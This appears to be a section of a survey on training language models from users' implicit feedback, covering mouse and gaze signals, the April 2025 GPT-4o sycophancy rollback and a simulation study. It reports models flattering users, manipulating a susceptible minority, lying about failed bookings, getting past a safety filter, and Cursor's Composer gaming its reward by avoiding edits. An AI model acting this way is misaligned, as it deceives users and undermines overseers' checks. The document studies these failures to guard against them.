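Giving the judge more information about the user can help, as it did in Wang and colleagues' benchmark of Chinese planning conversations. But a judge given the complaint can also reward a reply for obeying a user who was wrong. WildFeedback's checklist has a similar weakness. Researchers should report scores with and without the complaint, and treat a gain that appears only with the complaint as evidence of compliance.

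When tasks have known answers, the results don't depend on the choice of judge. *Language Models Can Learn from Verbal Feedback Without Scalar Rewards* (2025) trained a model on written feedback about its answers and measured its accuracy in mathematics. Casual comments in the style of an ordinary user raised accuracy from 27.0% to 32.8%, while precise comments in the style of a professional reviewer raised it to 35.3%. Even vague feedback can lead to more correct answers. But GPT-5-nano wrote both kinds of comment, and it may have spotted errors that a real user would have missed.

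## Mouse movements and gaze as signs of dissatisfaction

Nearly all the methods so far need the user to write something, either a private note or a follow-up message. Many people who dislike a reply write neither, but they still scroll, pause and look away. *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference* (Chang, Gomez and colleagues, 2026) tests whether mouse movements and gaze reveal which of two replies a reader prefers, and whether the predictions are good enough to train on. Its dataset is called IFLLM (Implicit Feedback for Large Language Models).

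### Recording how people read

The 83 participants came from Amazon Mechanical Turk, a website that pays people for small online tasks. Chang and colleagues dropped 24 whose gaze data and written summaries suggested they had paid little attention. The remaining 59 supplied the dataset of 1,336 questions. Workers saw two replies side by side for 695 questions and one reply for the other 641.

Each worker chose a Wikipedia topic, calibrated the webcam by clicking buttons around the screen, and asked at least three questions. The replies came from four models, including GPT-4o mini and Claude Sonnet 4.5. About ten times a second, the website logged the mouse position and the character the worker was looking at, as estimated from the webcam by a program called WebGazer. Workers then rated the replies from 1 to 5 and, when there were two, said which they preferred.

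The instructions also encouraged workers to move the mouse to wherever they were looking. Ordinary users have no reason to do this, so their mouse movements probably reveal less about what they read. Even with this instruction, mouse and gaze were only weakly correlated for short replies. The correlation was strong for longer ones, because workers had to put the mouse over the text box to scroll.

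### From movements to a prediction

Chang and colleagues turned each recording into a list of numbers, computing most of them once for the mouse and once for gaze.

| Kind of feature | Examples |
|---|---|
| Text | Length of the question and of each reply |
| Distance | The furthest character reached in each reply, also as a share of its length |
| Time | Time spent on each reply, and the difference and ratio between the two |
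| Order | Average position in the reply during each of 20 equal periods |
| Tracking | How often the worker's head was in the right place for the webcam |

Their best reward model is a random forest, which combines the predictions of many small decision trees. Suppose the woman with the stained rug saw both answers side by side, stopped at step three of the guide, and read the short answer to the end. The forest would probably predict she preferred the short answer, because workers tended to read further into replies they liked.

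The forest's input includes the length of the replies but not their words. To combine the words with behaviour, Chang and colleagues also trained ModernBERT, a small language model, on the question and both replies, followed by the name and value of each behavioural feature.

### What 64% accuracy means

Random guessing between two replies is right 50% of the time. ModernBERT reached about 55% from the text alone, and Claude Sonnet 4.6, which was not trained on these data, reached 53%. The forest reached 64%, or about 446 correct predictions out of 695, compared with ModernBERT's 386. Adding behaviour to the text raised ModernBERT's accuracy only to 59%.

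The task was hard for the text models. Capable models wrote both replies, and the workers didn't know the topics well, so few replies contained errors they would notice.

However, the 64% is probably too high. Chang and colleagues measured accuracy by five-fold cross-validation, which splits the data into five parts and tests the model on each part after training it on the other four. But they had already trained a forest on all the data to find the 50 most useful features, so the choice of features depended partly on the test examples. A forest with all the features, well over a hundred, reached 60.7%. Some of the difference may be a real benefit of removing useless features, but 60.7% is the safer estimate.

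The paper also doesn't mention keeping each worker's questions in the same fold. Since 27 workers did 80% of the tasks, the forest probably made most of its predictions about workers whose behavior was already in its training data. Chang and colleagues found that adding the identity of the five most active workers didn't help, which slightly eases this concern. Some of the features also cover the time when workers were entering their preferences. If the mouse passed over the preferred reply on its way to a button, the forest could have used a signal that ordinary browsing wouldn't provide.

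Other researchers have separated training users from test users more carefully. *Interaction Dynamics as a Reward Signal for LLMs* (2025) left out one of 76 users at a time and tested its models on that person. In *From User Behaviors to Satisfaction Judgments* (2026), Wang, Shi and colleagues kept all of one person's searches in either the training set or the test set. They predicted how people rated the AI-written summaries above search results. Even without special training, a language model's predictions correlated better with the real ratings when it was given behaviour such as clicks, reading times and the next search (0.41, compared with 0.35 without). This supports the idea that behaviour adds information beyond the text, although a search page offers more to click on than a chat does.

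### From predictions to DPO pairs

For each of the 695 comparisons, Chang and colleagues labelled the reply that the forest predicted the worker would prefer as chosen and the other as rejected. They used cross-validation predictions, so the forest never labelled an example it had trained on.

They then trained eight small models of roughly one to four billion parameters each. They first trained the models to imitate the logged replies, then trained them on the pairs with a variant of DPO that gives more weight to confident predictions. Plain DPO often made both replies less likely, so they added a term that raises the probability of the chosen reply.

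GPT-4.1 mini compared each model's answers from before and after the DPO stage on 300 other questions from the dataset, scoring them from 1 to 10. The table shows the average gain across the eight models.

| Source of the preferences | Accuracy (%) | Gain from DPO (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|
| Workers' own choices | – | 0.11 |
| ModernBERT, text only | 55.5 | 0.12 |
| ModernBERT, text and behaviour | 59.0 | 0.20 |
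| Forest without mouse data | 60.9 | 0.11 |
| Forest without gaze data | 62.7 | 0.35 |
| Forest with mouse and gaze | 64.2 | 0.19 |

The abstract reports that implicit feedback "nearly triples" the improvement in quality, which refers to the increase from 0.12 to 0.35 points. Training on the text model's predictions raised the average score from about 4.85 to 4.97, and training on the mouse-based predictions raised it from about 4.84 to 5.19. The abstract mentions the tripling alongside the 64% accuracy, but they come from different models, and the forest that reached 64% produced a gain of only 0.19 points.

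Training on the workers' own choices produced one of the smallest gains, even though the forest was only trained to predict those choices. Chang and colleagues point out that the choices came without a confidence score, so they had to use ordinary DPO for them. The missing scores can't fully explain the small gain, because the forest without mouse data did have confidence scores and produced no larger gain.

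Random variation between training runs could explain part of the pattern. The standard error of each gain is about 0.05, so the gap between 0.12 and 0.35 is unlikely to come from the choice of test questions. But that standard error doesn't include variation between training runs, and the paper reports no repeated runs, so the unusually large gain from mouse data is weak evidence that mouse movements show what users want.

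In a small check, human workers compared answers from Llama 3.2 3B, one of the eight models, on 30 questions. Training on the forest with mouse and gaze raised their overall score by 0.38 points, while training on the text model lowered it by 0.05. With GPT-4.1 mini as the judge, both raised the score by 0.47 on these questions. The check didn't include the mouse-only version that produced the largest gain.

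### A signal that ranks but doesn't explain

A recording might show that the woman skipped steps four to nine, or that she read step four three times, but not whether she was worried about the wool, didn't own the cleaning fluid, or found the guide too long. A written reaction of the kind ThoughtTrace collected can give the reason, so a rewriter can use it to produce a better reply, while mouse and gaze data can only help to choose between existing replies.

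This is enough for a preference pair when the user has seen two replies. It also avoids the hindsight problem, because both replies were written before anyone reacted to them. However, the user may have been happy with both replies and only slightly preferred one. The workers' ratings could show how often this happened, but Chang and colleagues haven't analysed them for this purpose.

Most chat products show only one reply, and the signal was much weaker for single replies. When Chang and colleagues used behaviour and length to predict a single reply's rating, their random forest explained only about 5% of the variation, so a company could hardly use it to find disliked replies in its logs. The forest also can't score a reply that nobody has read, so each new round of training needs new readers.

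*Optimizing Sparse Outcomes Through Dense Behavioral Signals via Value-Guided Preference Distillation* (Zhu, Cahn and colleagues, 2026) avoids this last limitation by predicting behaviour from the conversation itself. Its model estimates how likely a reply from Ash, a mental health chatbot, is to lead to each of 39 outcomes, such as a complaint, a long message or a return visit within days. For each of its weakest replies, Ash generates several alternatives, and the ones with the highest and lowest combined scores become a DPO pair. In a live test, more users returned to the trained chatbot.

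But a ranking without reasons can reward the wrong thing. In simulated conversations, Zhu and colleagues found that choosing replies only to draw longer messages from users increased signs of distress and encouraged users to dwell on their problems. Engaged and distressed users may both write a lot. Wang and colleagues describe a similar ambiguity in search, where a long visit to a web page after reading an AI summary may mean that the summary was inadequate or that it made the user curious.

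A user's inaction is ambiguous too. People often copy a useful factual answer but rarely copy a reply in casual conversation, however much they like it. In *Unbiased Reward Modeling from Implicit Feedback for LLM Alignment*, Wang, Yang and colleagues (2026) therefore estimate separately whether a user liked a reply and whether they were likely to act on it. Their method recovered preferences better than treating every uncopied reply as disliked, but they tested it only on simulated behaviour.

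Editing is much more informative. If a user corrects a paragraph that an assistant wrote, the new version can become the chosen reply and the original the rejected one, as *Principled Fine-tuning of LLMs from User-Edits* (2026) proposes. The edit shows what the user wanted, though not necessarily why. But people edit text mainly when they plan to use it, so this signal suits writing and coding assistants better than general chat.

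The coding company Cursor already trains its Composer model on user behaviour, including whether the model's edits remain in the code. Jackson, Trapani and colleagues report in *Improving Composer through real-time RL* that 2.28% more edits persisted and dissatisfied follow-ups fell by 3.13%. But at one point the model began asking questions to avoid risky edits, because code it didn't write couldn't lower its reward. Cursor noticed that the model was making fewer edits and changed the reward.

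### Differences between readers

Chang and colleagues found that some workers read replies steadily to the end, others went back partway through, and some barely read them at all. How far someone reads is a useful clue for workers who stop when they lose interest, but not for those who always finish. Workers also read the left-hand reply faster than the right-hand one, so spending less time on the left doesn't necessarily mean liking it less.

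A model could compare each reader with their own past behaviour, but this dataset is too small to test that properly. Apart from the 27 most active workers, most contributed only a few questions. Even for the whole group, an accuracy measured on 695 comparisons has a standard error of nearly two percentage points. The mouse-only forest's higher accuracy (62.7%, against 60.9% for the gaze-only forest) could therefore be due to chance. A convincing test would need many more people, natural mouse use, and results for users who were not in the training data.

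### Consent to tracking

An institutional review board approved the study. Workers consented on a page that mentioned the webcam, and they also saw a separate browser prompt for permission to use it. Chang and colleagues recorded gaze positions but no video, and anonymised the workers' identifiers before releasing the data.

A chat company would need similar permission to track gaze, and its users would have to calibrate their webcams. A browser's camera prompt wouldn't be enough, because users wouldn't learn from it that the company will estimate where they look and train a model on the result. Mouse tracking is easier to hide, since a website can record the cursor without a permission prompt. Chang and colleagues warn that their findings could encourage companies to track people without consent. Mouse movements can also reveal more than preferences about replies, since researchers have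 used them to predict people's demographics.

So far, the benefits of gaze tracking don't seem to justify the intrusion. Removing gaze data reduced the forest's accuracy by only 1.5 points, and the models trained without it improved more.

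## The GPT-4o update of April 2025: when user approval misleads

Training on users' reactions assumes that the replies users prefer are better. This assumption failed in April 2025, when OpenAI released an update to GPT-4o, one of the models behind ChatGPT. The new version was sycophantic, meaning it flattered users and agreed with them at the expense of honesty. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days after the release started.

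### How much OpenAI blamed the thumbs

OpenAI gave the details in *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, published within days of the release, and more fully in *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* on 2 May 2025. OpenAI trains its chat models partly by reinforcement learning, using several reward signals for things such as correctness, safety and whether users like the reply. The relative weights of these signals shape how the model behaves.

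The April update combined several changes, including fresher data and better use of memory and user feedback. It also added a reward signal based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. OpenAI's early assessment was that each change had looked beneficial by itself, but that together they weakened the main reward signal, which had been keeping sycophancy in check. It says that user feedback can sometimes favour agreeable replies, "likely amplifying the shift we saw". OpenAI gives no figure for the ratings' share of the effect and no results for a model trained without them, so their contribution could have been large or small.

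The earlier, simpler account was that OpenAI had focused too much on short-term feedback. Ryan Lowe, a former OpenAI researcher quoted in *GPT 4o Sycophancy Post Mortem*, went further and called it risky to include thumbs-up data at all.

### What the tests missed

OpenAI's automatic evaluations looked good, but none of the evaluations it used to approve releases tracked sycophancy. In an A/B test, the small group of users who tried the new model seemed to like it. Some expert testers felt the model's behaviour was slightly off. OpenAI released it anyway because of the users' response, and later called this the wrong decision.

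The A/B test was poorly suited to finding this fault. It measured thumbs ratings, choices between two replies, and usage. If users give flattery a thumbs up, a model trained on their ratings will flatter more, and its ratings in the test will improve.

OpenAI finished releasing the update on Friday 25 April. By Sunday it could see that something was wrong, and it changed the system prompt that night to limit the damage. On Monday it began a full rollback to the previous version, which took about 24 hours. Besides complimenting users excessively, the model had validated their doubts, fuelled their anger and urged them to act on impulse. OpenAI promised to test for sycophancy before future releases, to treat behaviour problems as grounds for blocking a release even when A/B results were good, and to give more weight to long-term satisfaction.

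### From thumbs to unspoken dissatisfaction

A thumbs-up or thumbs-down is explicit feedback, so this case isn't direct evidence about private notes or follow-up messages. But private notes and follow-up messages have the same central problem, because someone who has just read a reply can report how it struck them, which may have little to do with whether it is true or whether they will be glad of it next month.

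Other parts of the lesson apply less well to the methods in the previous sections. OpenAI rewarded approval directly, and reinforcement learning keeps generating new replies, so it can discover forms of flattery that nobody anticipated. Most of the methods here start from complaints and build preference pairs in which no user has rated the chosen reply. Such a pair can teach flattery only if the chosen reply is more flattering than the rejected one. SDPO is closer to OpenAI's case when a model learns continuously from its users, and Kleine Buening and colleagues warn that learning from follow-up messages could encourage misleading or evasive replies.

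Starting from complaints also avoids a problem with praise, which can reward a model for complying with improper requests. From each of two corpora, WildChat and LMSYS-Chat-1M, Liu and colleagues compared 1,000 user messages that led to praise, 1,000 that led to complaints, and 1,000 random ones. In both corpora, the messages that led to praise were slightly more toxic. When the researchers read examples, they found that users tended to praise the model for complying with such requests. In LMSYS, many of these were jailbreaks, attempts to get a model to ignore its safety rules, and the praise encouraged it to continue.

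Refusals made up less than 3% of replies in every group and were about as common before praise as before complaints. Few complaints therefore seem to be about refusals, although Peng and colleagues found some users objecting to appropriate refusals. The differences are rough because the same unreliable detector sorted the messages, but their direction is a good reason not to treat praised replies as safe examples to imitate.

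### A controlled study with simulated users

OpenAI's accounts don't isolate the effect of user feedback. Williams, Carroll and colleagues had already studied that effect in simulation, in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They started from Llama-3-8B-Instruct, a small model with safety training, and used about 128,000 opening situations written by Claude 3.5 Sonnet.

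| Setting | Situation | What the model learned to do |
|---|---|---|
| Therapy | The user wants to give in to a harmful habit, such as gambling | Encourage the habit |
| Booking | The booking tool fails, but the user can't see this | Claim success, or talk the user out of the trip |
| Advice | The user is unsure whether to try something harmful, such as smoking | Leave out the drawbacks |
| Politics | The user's question reveals a political opinion | Agree, however extreme the opinion |

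Another language model played the user and rated each reply from 1 to 10. The best-rated sixteenth of the conversations counted as thumbs up and the worst-rated sixteenth as thumbs down. The model trained on these with KTO, which doesn't need preference pairs, then held new conversations, and the cycle repeated until the ratings stopped rising. Harmful behaviour emerged within a few rounds, and larger models, up to Gemma 2 27B, learned it too.

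In the first experiments, every simulated user gave high ratings to harmful replies. That is implausible for therapy, so Williams and colleagues repeated that experiment with a mix of users and gave the model notes on each user's character. Even when only 2% of users rewarded harmful advice, the model learned to give it to them while treating the others properly. In another version, both kinds of user opened with identical messages, and the model had to tell them apart as they talked. It behaved harmfully in 75% of conversations with susceptible users and 20% of conversations with the others.

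Two safeguards were only partly effective. Mixing in ordinary safety data did little, even when it made up three quarters of the training data. Using GPT-4o-mini to filter out harmful conversations worked better in some settings. In the booking setting, this filtering stopped the model from lying about bookings, but the model learned to discourage users from booking at all. GPT-4o-mini often failed to flag this, although its prompt included the failed tool call and instructions to watch for hidden errors.

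Standard tests also mostly failed to detect the change. The trained models often scored about the same as the original on two sycophancy benchmarks and one toxicity benchmark, and the differences disappeared when 2% of users were susceptible. Adding safety data improved the scores but didn't make the therapy advice much safer. The flattery in OpenAI's model was probably easier to detect because it wasn't confined to a small group of users. A model that flattered only the most dependent users might have stayed in service much longer.

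We can't tell from the study how many real people would reward such behaviour, because the researchers wrote the prompts that made the simulated users reward it. Some of the situations are also artificial. The booking tool always fails, for example, and users who take harmful advice have a good experience. The experiment does show that a model can learn through training to find and exploit a small group of susceptible users if one exists. For evidence from real people, Williams and colleagues point to a study from the same year by Wen and others, in which training on human feedback made models better at misleading the people who judged their answers.

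Sycophancy may also come from the model that writes the training data. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) finds that DPO can pass on a teacher model's tendency to agree with users through data that seem harmless. This matters for ThoughtTrace, where GPT-5.4 wrote every chosen reply, and for the GPT-4 version of WildFeedback. If the rewriter is more sycophantic than the assistants it corrects, the trained model could become more sycophantic regardless of what the users wrote.

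### The argument about unwelcome truths

Suppose the woman with the stained rug had waited a week before asking for help. The assistant tells her, correctly, that the stain will probably never come out completely, and she dislikes the answer. The argument that training on her dissatisfaction could reward flattery has five steps:

1. A user may dislike a reply because it is wrong, because it is badly presented, or because it is true and unwelcome.
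2. A dissatisfaction label looks the same in all these cases.
3. The usual procedure therefore rejects the honest reply and asks for one that would have satisfied her.
4. A more hopeful answer would have satisfied her.
5. DPO makes the hopeful answer more likely and the honest one less likely, including for other people with old stains.

The first two steps are hard to dispute, but nobody knows how often unwelcome truths cause complaints. None of ThoughtTrace's reaction types covers such complaints, so a note expressing one would be placed under another type, probably content relevance. The closest category in WildFeedback, "unrealistic expectation", was uncommon. These complaints are probably more frequent in conversations about health, relationships or the user's own work than in requests for recipes and travel plans. Even a small share could matter, because DPO tends to exaggerate consistent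 differences.

The fourth step is the weakest, because it depends on the rewriter. A good rewriter could keep the bad news and add something useful, such as how to make the stain less visible. This might satisfy the user nearly as much as false hope would.

A written reason also gives the rewriter more information than a rating. "Too long", "you've confused wool with cotton" and "I was hoping it could be saved" call for different corrections, but a thumbs down would be the same for all three.

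But a user's stated reason is more useful for telling bad presentation from bad content than for telling errors from unwelcome truths. If the woman refuses to believe that the stain is permanent, she will write that the assistant is wrong, as she would if she had caught a real mistake. The rewriter has to know which of them is right but can't tell from her note. She might also call the answer unhelpful because that sounds more respectable than her real reason.

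Developers can tell the rewriter to keep correct facts and respect safety limits, much as Shi and colleagues told the writers of WildFeedback's chosen replies to keep them safe. The filter's failure in the booking experiment is a warning about relying on instructions. But training in that experiment favoured any behaviour that pleased users and got past the filter, so the model kept learning to exploit gaps in it. A rewriter that isn't being trained isn't under that pressure. If it judges that the original reply was correct and clear, the developer can drop the pair.

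### Has anyone measured sycophancy after this training?

This gap remains in the main studies of training on written dissatisfaction, by Jin and colleagues (ThoughtTrace), Liu and colleagues (rewrites) and Kleine Buening and colleagues (SDPO). None of the benchmarks they used measures sycophancy.

The DRIFT study included safety checks. Wang and colleagues used AdvBench, a set of harmful requests, to measure how often jailbreaks succeeded, and ToxiGen to measure toxicity on a scale from 1 to 5.

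| Model | Jailbreak success | Toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | 0.01 | 1.56 |
| DRIFT, round 1 | 0.02 | 1.54 |
| DRIFT, round 2 | 0.01 | 1.58 |

The paper labels the jailbreak figures as percentages, but they are probably fractions (0.01 means 1%), because AdvBench has only about 500 requests and a single success would be 0.2%. Either way, training on complaints didn't noticeably weaken the model's refusals or make it more toxic. These results don't measure sycophancy, though, since a model can refuse to help build a bomb and still tell a user that a bad business plan is brilliant.

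Williams and colleagues used two benchmarks that would be suitable tests. One measures how much a model's accuracy on quiz questions falls when the user suggests a wrong answer with a remark such as "I think the answer is...". The other measures whether the model's comments on a poem, an argument or a solution become kinder when the user claims to have written it. Researchers could run both on a model trained on feedback-guided rewrites and on one trained on rewrites from scratch. If only the first model became more sycophantic, the users' feedback would be the likely cause.

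Since manipulative models passed these benchmarks in the simulation, researchers should also test models on requests that resemble the training data and have an unwelcome honest answer, such as the question about the week-old stain. A judge would need to know the correct answer and check whether the model still gives it, rather than choose the reply a disappointed user would prefer.
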